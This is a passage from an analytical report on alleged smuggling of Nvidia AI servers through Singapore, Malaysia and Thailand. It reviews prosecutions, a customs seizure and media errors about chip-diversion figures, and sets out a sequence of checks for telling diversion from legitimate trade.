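Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by early December 2026, but they have brought two other cases over AI servers sold through Southeast Asia. Prosecutors in Singapore accuse five people and six companies of offenses connected with servers that went to Malaysia, in a case they valued at $390 million. Prosecutors in New York accuse three men linked to Super Micro of conspiring to send servers to China through a company that bought $2.5 billion worth. In October 2026, Malaysian customs stopped a falsely declared shipment of 30 servers. As far as is publicly known, none of these cases began with someone noticing an odd trade figure.

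### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore's police raided several companies on February 26, 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the home affairs minister said the investigation began with an anonymous tip that did not come from any government. It did not start from Nvidia's Singapore billing figures, although Parliament had discussed that revenue eight days before the raids.

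Shanmugam said Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He did not know whether the servers had stayed there. He said investigators thought they might contain Nvidia chips, but he would not say for certain that they did.

Two weeks later, prosecutors said in court that the transactions totaled $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). Epoch AI attributes about $250 million of this to the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology business, and $140 million to Li Ming, who prosecutors say controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life.

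The defendants allegedly lied about who would use the servers. Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reports that three Aperia executives allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li allegedly told Super Micro that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life, and that the company would keep the servers and lease them to other companies. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* summarizes an earlier version of the charges, which also mentioned promises not to transfer the servers to unauthorized third parties.

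Prosecutors added a fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, on November 13, 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that he faces 41 money-laundering charges over 917 servers that two companies he helped run, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired from Aperia International. *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) puts the purchases at more than $100 million. A total of $100 million would average about $109,000 per server, roughly a third of the $320,000 assumed earlier for an eight-chip machine, so either the true total is much higher or many of the servers were smaller or cheaper.

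No conviction had been reported by mid-November 2026. Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges against them, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026). Their lawyers describe the deals as commercial transactions that had to comply with several countries' rules, and want the court to take "regulatory flux" into account.

The charges are for fraud, fraudulent trading and money laundering, and a court could convict every defendant without deciding where the servers ended up. Epoch AI still includes the $390 million of servers, or about 15,600 H100s, in its list of allegedly diverted or missing chips. It then lowers its estimate to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have reached China. These servers make up less than 6 percent of the computing power on the list, so they have little effect on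 its estimate of total smuggling.

### Why the Singapore servers did not stand out

The $390 million equals 1.6 percent of what Nvidia billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025. But that figure may not include the servers, because Nvidia's customers in these deals would have been Dell, Super Micro and Asus, not the companies in Singapore that bought the finished machines. The sales would count as Singapore revenue only if one of the server makers paid Nvidia from an office there. The billing figure that alarmed so many people probably has little to do with the fraud that prosecutors allege.

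Customs data would not have exposed the trade either. The $390 million in the case averages about $24 million a month over the 16 months from November 2023 to February 2025. Taiwan's exports of computer equipment to Malaysia averaged $407 million a month in 2024, and their ordinary fluctuations included a fall of $493 million between January and February 2025, more than the case's total. Singapore's and Malaysia's records of their trade in all goods differed by $23.3 billion in 2010, about 60 times the case's total.

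A larger scheme of the same kind would have been just as hard to recognize. Singapore's statistics can record servers going to Malaysia, as these did, but not what a buyer told Dell. If Aperia sold the 917 servers to the other two companies while they were in Singapore, the sale created no customs record, even though it could be important evidence against the claim that Aperia would use the servers itself.

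The police have also had trouble tracing such servers. In November 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described a wider investigation into companies that exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*. The police could not rely on the companies' declarations and needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up. The ministry complained that Super Micro had provided "limited cooperation" and that repeated requests to American authorities had produced little. Monthly trade totals will not be enough for an outside analyst to find the servers if investigators who can question suspects and seize documents need foreign records to do so.

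### The Super Micro indictment

On March 19, 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men used a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1," as a front for buyers in China. The company allegedly claimed to be the end user of servers it bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, and they say the defendants deceived its compliance staff, among others.

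Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). AsiaOne's article of the same title (2026) reports four offenses, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. His plea is the strongest confirmation so far that the scheme existed, but it does not establish Liaw's guilt or how many servers reached China.

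Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang's position is less clear. Prosecutors called him a fugitive in March, but Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty.

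Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on Super Micro servers over two years. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth of them went to China, all between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled servers. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, for example, wrote on the day of the announcement that the three men were accused of helping smuggle at least that much to China.

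The $510 million is also a poor estimate of the total, because it is a minimum for a few weeks. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors allege that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. If that is true of the servers' value as well as their number, the total is more than $1.25 billion.

### OBON and the capacity test

The indictment does not name Company-1. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and reported that Alibaba was one of several final customers. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). American authorities have not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment.

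If the identification is right, the capacity test used for Malaysia can be applied here too. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, roughly half of them Blackwell-generation B200s. The table scales that number down to the smaller dollar amounts and uses the middle assumptions for power.

| Servers | Value | Chips | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to China in April and May 2025, according to prosecutors | at least $510 million | about 16,000 | 32 MW |
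| Half of Company-1's purchases | $1.25 billion | 40,000 | 78 MW |
| All of Company-1's purchases | $2.5 billion | 80,000 | 156 MW |

All 80,000 chips would need 125 MW under the low assumptions and 202 MW under the high ones. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of data-center capacity. If the total was 300 MW, one little-known company would have needed about half of it in the middle case.

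Thailand as a whole would still have passed the test, because 156 MW is less than 300 MW. Only the company's result looks suspicious. In May 2024 OBON announced that it would put Nvidia servers in a small data center in Bangkok, and prosecutors allege that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it was buying. A company can rent space in other buildings or countries, so an investigator would have to ask for its leases before drawing a conclusion. But a buyer that really planned to run 80,000 chips should have had those leases and large electricity bills.

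The test would not have given an early warning. Company-1 accounted for nearly $100 million of Super Micro's revenue in the quarter to June 2024. At the same price per chip, that is about 3,200 chips, which need only 6 MW and could fit in a small data center. The purchases became implausible only as they accumulated, and by then many of the servers may already have left.

### What OBON's import records added

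Bloomberg also compared the indictment with OBON's own imports under the trade code for AI servers, using records from the company Big Trade Data. The records closely fit the prosecutors' account. OBON's imports fell steeply around October 2024, when Super Micro audited Company-1 and paused its shipments. They recovered in 2025, climbed sharply in April and May, and then slowed again before another audit in August.

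The matching pauses support the claim that OBON was Company-1, because an unrelated importer would be unlikely to have them. They are weaker evidence that the servers went to China, since a lawful buyer would also have imported less while its supplier was holding back shipments. The rise in April and May came just before the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for Thailand, so an honest company could have been stockpiling. Without the indictment, an analyst would probably have found that explanation convincing.

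Taiwan's record $2.74 billion of exports to Malaysia in April 2025 produced headlines about chips being diverted through Malaysia. But if OBON was Company-1, the largest batch of servers that prosecutors say reached China around that time went through Thailand. That batch's $510 million equals only 2 percent of the $25.3 billion of AI-related imports that China and Hong Kong recorded in April and May, too little to stand out in such an erratic series.

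### Thirty servers declared as electrical components

In October 2026, Malaysian customs stopped a $12.2 million shipment declared as "electric components." It contained 30 servers worth an average of about $407,000 each, which is plausible for a recent eight-chip AI server. The seizure is good evidence of a false declaration, but not of a shipment to China, because officials have not disclosed where the servers were going. The shipper may have broken Malaysia's permit rule whatever the destination was.

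A false description makes two trade figures wrong. If these servers had left the country, Malaysia's recorded exports of processing units (8471.50) would have been $12.2 million too low, and its recorded exports of some electrical product would have been too high by the same amount. An analyst counting Malaysia's AI server exports would have missed 30 servers.

The extra $12.2 million would not have stood out among re-exports either. The shipment was worth about 50 million ringgit, or 0.07 percent of the 71.6 billion ringgit of goods that Malaysia re-exported in April 2026.

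The same entry looks much stranger on a single customs form. If each server weighed 130 kilograms, the shipment weighed 3.9 tonnes and was worth more than $3,000 per kilogram, far more than ordinary cables, switches or power supplies are worth per kilogram. A customs officer could notice that only if the shipper had declared the true value.

False declarations also make the published data least reliable for detecting smuggling. Honest exporters declare their AI servers under the server code, so that code mostly measures lawful trade. Stricter export controls give smugglers more reason to avoid the code, so recorded server exports to China could fall while real exports rise.

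### Tips, audits and customs records

| Case | First known signal | Later evidence | What trade data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | Anonymous tip | Statements to suppliers, company and bank records | Nothing that outsiders noticed |
| Super Micro | Fast-growing sales to one customer | Audits, messages, surveillance footage, guilty plea | OBON's imports fitted the timeline afterwards |
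| October 2026 seizure | Customs interception | The servers themselves | The shipment was under the wrong description |

The Super Micro case comes closest to a statistical discovery. According to Bloomberg, Super Micro ordered its October 2024 audit because sales to Company-1 had risen so quickly. Like the jump in Malaysian imports, this rise had several possible explanations. But Super Micro knew which customer was responsible and could ask to see the machines, whereas someone looking at Malaysia's imports did not know who the buyers were.

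Even then, the signal did not quickly establish whether servers were being diverted. Super Micro resumed shipments after the 2024 pause and lifted another brief hold in April 2025, the month when prosecutors say the $510 million of shipments began. Prosecutors allege that at the August audit the defendants displayed thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. Several days later, the Commerce Department asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The prosecutors' other evidence includes encrypted messages about quantities and delivery locations in China, which bear directly on where the servers went.

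Some alleged schemes never reach the trade data. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people whom American authorities accused in March 2026 of trying to buy servers for China through supposed customers in Thailand. One order, from October 2023, was for 750 servers worth $170 million. A company's compliance checks stopped it, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. Neither order produced a shipment, so no customs agency would have had a record of them. The evidence is largely a set of chat messages.

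Import records that name the buyer are the only trade data that might have given a useful lead before the Super Micro indictment. By May 2025, an analyst could have compared OBON's imports with its small announced data center and asked where the other servers were. The same search would also have turned up Megaspeed, distributors that never meant to run the servers, and cloud companies buying ahead of the May deadline. An investigator would still have needed inspections to tell these companies apart.

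## How mistaken claims about chip diversion spread

These trade figures often changed between the company filings or customs tables they came from and the headlines and social media posts where most people saw them. Two alarming claims from 2025 can be traced. One was that the Chinese company DeepSeek had 50,000 banned H100 chips, perhaps obtained through Singapore. The other was that Malaysia's "GPU imports" had risen 3,400 percent in 2025. Nvidia and others answered such claims with reassurances, some of which were no more accurate.

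### From 50,000 Hoppers to 50,000 H100s

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. R1 competed with OpenAI's best models, but DeepSeek reported a training cost of under $6 million and said it had only H800s and older A100s. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, did not believe DeepSeek's account of its chips. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he told CNBC that week (McKenna, 2025, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*). He added that the company couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. On January 27, Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of Wang's comments.

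The number probably began as an estimate of DeepSeek's Hopper chips. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, as well as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China. In *DeepSeek Debates*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on January 31, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hoppers and warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100." The first two columns here show the firm's breakdown by model, as reported in *DeepSeek* by the German technology site heise.

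| Chip | Estimated number | Legal to export to China? | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | No, since its release | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, as of January 2025 | 4,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | | 24,500 |

The last column assumes that an H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's peak speed. It counts an H800 as a full H100 because Nvidia had slowed the links between H800s but not the chips' computing speed. On these figures, calling all 50,000 chips H100s doubled the estimate of DeepSeek's computing power and multiplied by five the number of chips that must have been smuggled. Smuggling 10,000 chips, worth about $300 million at $30,000 each, would still be serious, but the 10,000 figure is also only an estimate.

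Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, had made the same mistake in interviews. He explains in a footnote to *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that he had assumed the reports meant H100s because the H100 is by far the best known Hopper chip. heise suspects a similar misunderstanding in Wang's case. The correction matters a lot for the question of diversion, although Amodei thought it didn't "change the situation much." His own essay argues that much of DeepSeek's stock was legal when shipped.

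News sites had meanwhile reported Wang's remark with more certainty than he had expressed. Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* attributed the figure to Wang and kept the word "understanding" in the text. The Express Tribune began its quotation after that word and wrote that Wang had "confirmed" the use of banned H100s. TweakTown's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs says CEO* added H200s, which Wang had not mentioned in the remark, and stated as fact that DeepSeek was training on both. Sherwood News was more careful, describing most of the suspicions as speculation.

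Many of these articles also used the size of DeepSeek's chip stockpile to judge whether it had been honest about one model. DeepSeek had reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. A company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them, so both numbers could be true.

heise had put DeepSeek's total at about 60,000 Nvidia processors, including 10,000 A100s that its parent company bought in 2021, before there were any export controls. By April 2025 the estimate had become a minimum in a House committee's report, which cited SemiAnalysis for the claim that DeepSeek had "at least 60,000 Nvidia processors," according to Claims Journal (2025).

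The H20's legal status also changed. The leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025) correctly wrote in a letter of January 29, 2025, that export controls did not cover the chip. The government began requiring a license for it that April. In July, Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025) described DeepSeek's app as running on "export controlled" chips and gave roughly 30,000 H20s as the example. The label was accurate by then, but it made purchases that were probably legal sound like violations.

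Later evidence has supported DeepSeek's account at least in part. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, quoted Nvidia records that attribute R1's performance to a design optimized for H800s. DeepSeek could have bought H800s legally for most of 2023. The records don't rule out that DeepSeek also had some H100s.

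### How Singapore became part of the DeepSeek story

On January 31, 2025, Bloomberg reported that White House and FBI officials were trying to find out whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had been using chips that could not legally be shipped to China. Its source said organized smuggling had come out of countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Reuters could not determine whether DeepSeek had used such chips, according to The Standard's version of the story, *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips source says*. Both news agencies relied on unnamed sources, and neither reported that officials had reached a conclusion.

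Mothership's *US govt looking into whether DeepSeek beat export ban* (2025), which summarizes the Bloomberg report, takes the revenue figure from the committee leaders' January letter. In it, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote that Singapore made up 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, citing it as an example of a third country with "a high risk of diversion." They did not claim that DeepSeek's chips had come through Singapore. But where Nvidia had disclosed that most of the shipments went to locations other than Singapore, they wrote that most "ultimately went to users outside of Singapore." "Ultimately" suggests that the goods passed through Singapore first, and in the next sentence they demanded a crackdown on transshipment there.

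On the day of the letter, Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia chips and "found their ways around it," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). He did not specify the type of chip or the route in that remark. He did not yet run the department, so his statement did not come from its inquiry.

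Other writers then linked the revenue to DeepSeek by measuring its growth from the company's founding. An X account called KobeissiLetter calculated that Nvidia's sales to Singapore had grown by 740 percent since DeepSeek was founded in May 2023. The growth was real, but Nvidia's total revenue grew almost fivefold between the quarters ending in April 2023 and October 2024, so Singapore's share only doubled. DeepSeek's founding had no known connection to this growth, and counting from the founding of any other company in May 2023 would have produced the same figure.

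The claim soon spread from one outlet to the next. Zuhair repeated it on the hardware site Wccftech in *The US Is Now Investigating Whether Singapore Is Responsible*. Taiwan's Liberty Times cited Wccftech, and TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Probes DeepSeek’s Acquisition of Banned AI Chips* (2025) cited the Liberty Times on February 3. TrendForce named each source in this chain, which many outlets do not do. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. investigates whether DeepSeek smuggled Nvidia AI GPUs via Singapore* used a better measure, the rise in Singapore's share from 9 to 22 percent.

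News coverage also changed the subject of the inquiry. BenarNews' *Malaysia challenges US suspicions about country as hub for banned AI chips* described the Reuters report as about H100s that reached DeepSeek through Singapore and Malaysia. Reuters had not specified H100s, and its source had mentioned those countries in connection with smuggling in general. Tech Monitor wrote that officials were asking about chips "such as the H20" and that American rules prohibited their sale to China, but the rules did not prohibit H20 sales at the time.

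Two senators used news of the investigation to support the suspicion behind it. Warren and Hawley (2025) wrote to Lutnick on February 3 that DeepSeek had needed H800s "and possibly the more advanced H100," citing Bloomberg's article about the investigation in a footnote. They had stronger sources for smuggling in general, including a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from July 2024, but those were not about DeepSeek.

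Small errors persisted after Singapore's government explained the billing. TechSpot placed the minister's figures in the quarter to October 2023 instead of 2024, so a reader who checked Nvidia's filing for that quarter would have found 15 percent instead of 22. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek GPU smuggling probe shows Nvidia's Singapore GPU sales* gave the share as 28 percent, which matches neither the quarterly figure nor the 18 percent for the fiscal year. On the site's forum, one reader concluded that China was getting "over a quarter of all GPUs." Others objected that a billing address doesn't show where the chips are delivered, and one compared Singapore to Arkansas, where Walmart has its headquarters but receives very few of its orders.

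None of these articles and letters contained evidence linking a Singapore invoice to a chip at DeepSeek. The arrests in Singapore that February made the link seem stronger. WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025) described recent enforcement as "following" DeepSeek's alleged use of restricted chips. The order of events is correct, but the fraud investigation had begun with an anonymous tip.

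### The path of the 3,400 percent headline

The Malaysian claim began with official data. In April 2025, Tom's Hardware reported Taiwan's exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia and explained that the category ranged from cheap laptops to AI servers, but its headline already described these exports as a "chip shipment surge."

On May 8 the anonymous analyst kakashiii111 posted the April total on X under the title "Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record." The post relabeled the computer category as GPUs and, according to Nenni's copy, gave the 3,400 percent as an increase from 2023. The Taiwanese site TechNews reported on the post, and TrendForce summarized the TechNews report in English on May 12. TrendForce put "NVIDIA GPU Imports" in its headline but explained near the end that the trade codes could not separate AI servers from basic laptops.

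That explanation did not spread. *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny* (Ali, 2025) left it out, though it correctly compared April with the same month two years earlier. Tom's Hardware also left it out of its second article, only a month after explaining the category. That article's headline put the whole rise "in 2025," while the text still gave the comparison with 2023.

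The articles based on these mostly repeated the headline. Law (2025), in *Malaysia Sees A 3,400% Increase In GPU Imports This Year*, also wrote that import "volume" had risen, although the data are in dollars and newer servers cost more. ITC.ua (2025) presented the increase as a forecast, writing that Malaysia was "set to see" a 3,400 percent jump. *In 2025, Malaysia significantly increased its imports of graphics cards* (2025), a blog post by the web hosting company HostZealot, described the servers as graphics cards. SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025) omitted the percentage and attributed the dollar totals to "Taiwan customs data" without mentioning the post.

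| Date in 2025 | Article or post | Goods | Period of the rise | Code caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Tom's Hardware | Computer systems; "chip" in headline | Year to March, and since March 2023 | Yes |
| May 8 | kakashiii111 | Nvidia AI chips, GPUs | Since 2023 | No |
| May 12 | TrendForce | Nvidia GPUs in headline | Annual and monthly totals | Yes |
| May 12 | Ali | GPUs | Since the same month of 2023 | No |
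| By May 13 | Tom's Hardware | GPUs | "In 2025" in headline, since 2023 in text | No |
| May 13 | Law | GPUs | "This Year" in headline, since 2023 in text | No |
| May 13 | HostZealot | Graphics cards | "In 2025" in headline, since 2023 in text | No |
| Mid-May | ITC.ua | GPUs | Forecast for 2025, then since 2023 | No |

Simple multiplication would have shown that the headline was wrong. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in these categories were $4.88 billion in 2024, so a 3,400 percent rise in 2025 would have brought them to about $171 billion. That is well above Nvidia's worldwide revenue of roughly $130 billion in fiscal 2025.

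Tom's Hardware's second article also contained a clue that the label was wrong. It gave the growth from March 2023 to March 2025 as 3,400 percent in one paragraph and 55,117 percent in the next. Both figures can be right only if they cover different goods, so an editor who noticed the discrepancy would have had to ask what "GPUs" meant. A reader complained below the article that the site should have found the official source instead of relying on an X user.

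SemiMedia and ITC.ua made a subtler mistake, treating two figures that cover almost entirely the same shipments as separate evidence. Both reported $1.96 billion of "GPU" imports for March, then added that Taiwan had exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia that month. SemiMedia presented the second figure as a parallel trend, and ITC.ua presented it as confirmation of the first.

Writers also grew more confident about a link to China without any new evidence. Tom's Hardware wrote that the rise "potentially raises some concerns" about rerouting. Law called evasion of the American ban one of the "widely accepted reasons" for the rise, and HostZealot thought a connection with the ban "most likely." The figures were roughly sound because they came from Taiwan's government, but the reposts got the product and the period wrong, and the data did not identify a buyer.

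### Denials and reassurances

In May 2025 Nvidia stated that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. More than two months earlier, Singapore had charged three men over servers thought to contain Nvidia chips. Nvidia declined to comment on that case when CNBC asked about it in March, according to NBC Miami's *Nvidia's unofficial exports to China face scrutiny after arrest of silicon smugglers* (2025). The Singapore charges did not establish that anything had reached China, but journalists and researchers had been publishing evidence of smuggled chips in China since 2023. Nvidia could reasonably have said that no court had yet proved a large case, but its claim that there was no evidence was wrong even based on what was public then.

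It looks worse in hindsight, because the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly went to China in April and May 2025. The New York Times reported later that year that experts estimated perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips had been smuggled. According to kakashiii111, Jensen Huang was still denying that August that there was any evidence of smuggling. In December 2026, Huang conceded that smugglers had taken some chips to China.

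In February 2025, Wong Siew Hai, president of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association, told BenarNews that "everything is accounted for." He reasoned that Nvidia sells only to approved vendors and vets legally purchased chips before anyone builds them into servers. Both checks happen before the finished server changes hands, so they would not stop a buyer from reselling it. A month later, the trade minister formed a task force to tighten the rules on Nvidia chips after American pressure, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysian customs has since seized falsely declared servers, and by December 2026 the government was asking Washington who the importers were. Wong may have been right about the vendors he knew, but Malaysia had no system that could have justified saying everything was accounted for.

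The billing explanation also led to false reassurance. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware only that Singapore revenue "does not indicate diversion to China," but Tom's Hardware then wrote that most of the shipments went "elsewhere, not China." Nvidia had said in its filing only that they went to locations other than Singapore.

Zuhair read the same note in opposite ways within a year. In his article on the DeepSeek inquiry, he took the difference between billing and shipping to imply that Nvidia knew about possible loopholes. After Nvidia's August 2025 results, he concluded in *NVIDIA’s Singapore Revenue Hits Record High, Now Second to the U.S* that chips could not be going from Singapore to China. He relied on Nvidia's 99 percent figure for US-based customers, which does not show where the servers went after the sale. The note is about invoices, so it supports neither conclusion.

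An arithmetic error in a CNBC article carried by NBC Miami understated how large Nvidia's shipments to Singapore could have been. The article put them at less than 2 percent of revenue, "about $473 million," which is 2 percent of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore. Nvidia had disclosed that they were less than 2 percent of its total revenue, a ceiling of $2.6 billion, which is more than five times as high.

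A company's denial can also gain authority when a government repeats it. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, in its *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025), quoted Nvidia as having no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. The ministry did not endorse this or report any check of its own, but TrendForce described it as "affirming" Nvidia's position. The government's independent figures on deliveries came more than two weeks later.

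### Shared causes

In most of these cases, someone replaced a technical term with a more familiar one. Writers changed "Hoppers" to "H100s" and "computers" to "GPUs", and CNBC's article described a share of total revenue as a share of Singapore's revenue. The replacement was usually shorter and easier to understand, which helps explain why nobody corrected it. Headlines also tended to omit qualifications that were in the text, as did later writers when they shortened quotations.

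Repetition then made weak claims look well supported. At least seven English-language articles on Malaysia's April imports took their figures from one X post, directly or through another outlet, so they count as one source on whether the goods were GPUs. An analyst can often detect a shared source by comparing numbers. All seven articles give $2.74 billion and $6.45 billion, and four repeat the post's estimate of 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue, which would not appear in any customs table.

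Many of the speakers had something to gain. Nvidia wanted to keep selling, and analysts at Mizuho estimated in March 2025 that a complete ban on its exports to China could cost it $4 billion to $5 billion that year. Malaysia's chip industry wanted foreign investment. Moolenaar, Warren and Amodei were arguing for tighter controls. Claims from interested parties need checking, but they can still be right. Nvidia's explanation of the Singapore revenue has held up fairly well, and Amodei published a correction that made his earlier claim less dramatic.

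### False claims and unsupported ones

Some of these claims conflict with known facts. Others might be true, but the evidence offered for them did not show it.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s | False | It estimated about 10,000 H100s among 50,000 Hoppers |
| DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s | Unsupported | No one has published an inventory |
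| DeepSeek got banned chips through Singapore | Unsupported | The revenue share shows where customers paid |
| The H20 was banned in China in January 2025 | False | The license requirement came in April |
| Malaysia's GPU imports rose 3,400 percent in 2025 | False | The comparison was with 2023, and the category was wider |
| Most of those imports went on to China | Unsupported | Export data do not follow goods after arrival |
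| There was no evidence of diversion in May 2025 | False | Journalists and researchers had already published some |
| Everything in Malaysia was accounted for | Unsupported when made, later contradicted | The government did not have a list of the chips' importers |
| The billing note rules out diversion from Singapore to China | False | It does not cover resale |

People who debunk a false claim often go on to reject a similar claim that is merely unsupported. The 3,400 percent headline was wrong, but the seizures of 2026 suggest that smugglers did use Malaysia. In May 2025, dismissing the Malaysian route because the headline was wrong would have been the same kind of mistake as believing in the route because of the headline.

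## How to tell diversion from legitimate trade

The largest gap in the seven cases, $24 billion between Taiwanese and American records under one product code, was harmless. The only case with a guilty plea so far concerns servers worth about a tenth as much, which nobody had noticed in trade statistics. The size of an anomaly is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone diverted chips. It matters more whether the record identifies a buyer, rather than just a country's import total, because a buyer can produce leases, electricity bills and serial numbers.

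### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Apparent anomaly | Best innocent explanation | Decisive test | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Singapore revenue | A small country pays for a fifth of Nvidia's sales | Customers paid from Singapore for goods sent elsewhere | Sales by shipping destination | False positive |
| Malaysia's server imports | Taiwan's exports to Malaysia almost quadrupled in 2024 and kept rising | New data centers | Equipment lists for each building | Data centers could explain most of it, but a sizable leak would not show |
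| Taiwan and the United States | $24 billion missing under one code | The two countries use different codes | Adding up the codes | False positive, though an older $8.8 billion gap remains unexplained |
| Mexico | Servers enter and soon leave for another country | Assembly for American data centers | Comparing quantities in and out, factory by factory | Ordinary assembly |
| China and Malaysia | China recorded $3.2 billion more than Malaysia | Malaysian-made servers sold through other hubs | Individual customs declarations and cargo weights | Unresolved |
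| Megaspeed | An audit did not find 50,000 chips | Storage and late arrivals | A count by serial number | Unresolved, with no charges |
| Prosecutions in Singapore and New York | Buyers allegedly lied about who would use the servers | The buyers meant to use or lease them out | Messages, contracts and delivery records | One guilty plea in New York; no convictions reported in Singapore |

Each verdict applies only to the anomaly, not to the country as a whole. Singapore's billing figure was a false positive, but prosecutors there still have a $390 million case over servers that passed through the city.

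In the first four cases the published numbers were roughly right, but readers wrongly assumed that goods were delivered to the country where they were billed, or that two agencies used the same code for the same board. Reading the footnotes carefully would have prevented these mistakes, but better data on smuggling would not have.

The Malaysian surge is harder to dismiss than the Singapore revenue because the servers physically arrived. An analyst can show that Malaysia had room for them, but not what happened to any particular rack. The gap between China's and Malaysia's records is even harder to dismiss because it includes goods that reached China, though only the two customs agencies can identify those goods. For Megaspeed and the Bangkok company OBON, the question in each case is whether a single owner has the machines.

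### An order for the checks

The checks that need only published data are a sensible place to start, since they take little effort and remove most false positives. If the anomaly disappears after any check, the analyst can stop, because the figure is not evidence of diversion.

| Check | Who holds the data | What a failed check justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify what the record counts | Company filings and statistical manuals, mostly public | Correcting the claim |
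| 2. Put both records on the same basis: country, price and period | Both customs agencies, partly public | Asking an agency how it records the trade |
| 3. Add up the possible codes over several months | Customs agencies, mostly public | Looking for other codes and routes |
| 4. Subtract legal sales | Nvidia, server makers and BIS, the American export control agency | Publishing the gap as unexplained |
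| 5. Run the capacity test | Data-center operators, landlords and power companies | Asking suppliers and operators where the chips are |
| 6. Examine the buyer | Company registries, banks, suppliers and customs | A pause in shipments, or an official inquiry |
| 7. Count serial numbers and find the end user | Nvidia, server makers, operators and police | An accusation, if the evidence places chips with an unauthorized user |

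This order may soon be useful in Hong Kong. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications to sell H200 chips to China case by case, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had let some in but had not approved imports on a large scale.

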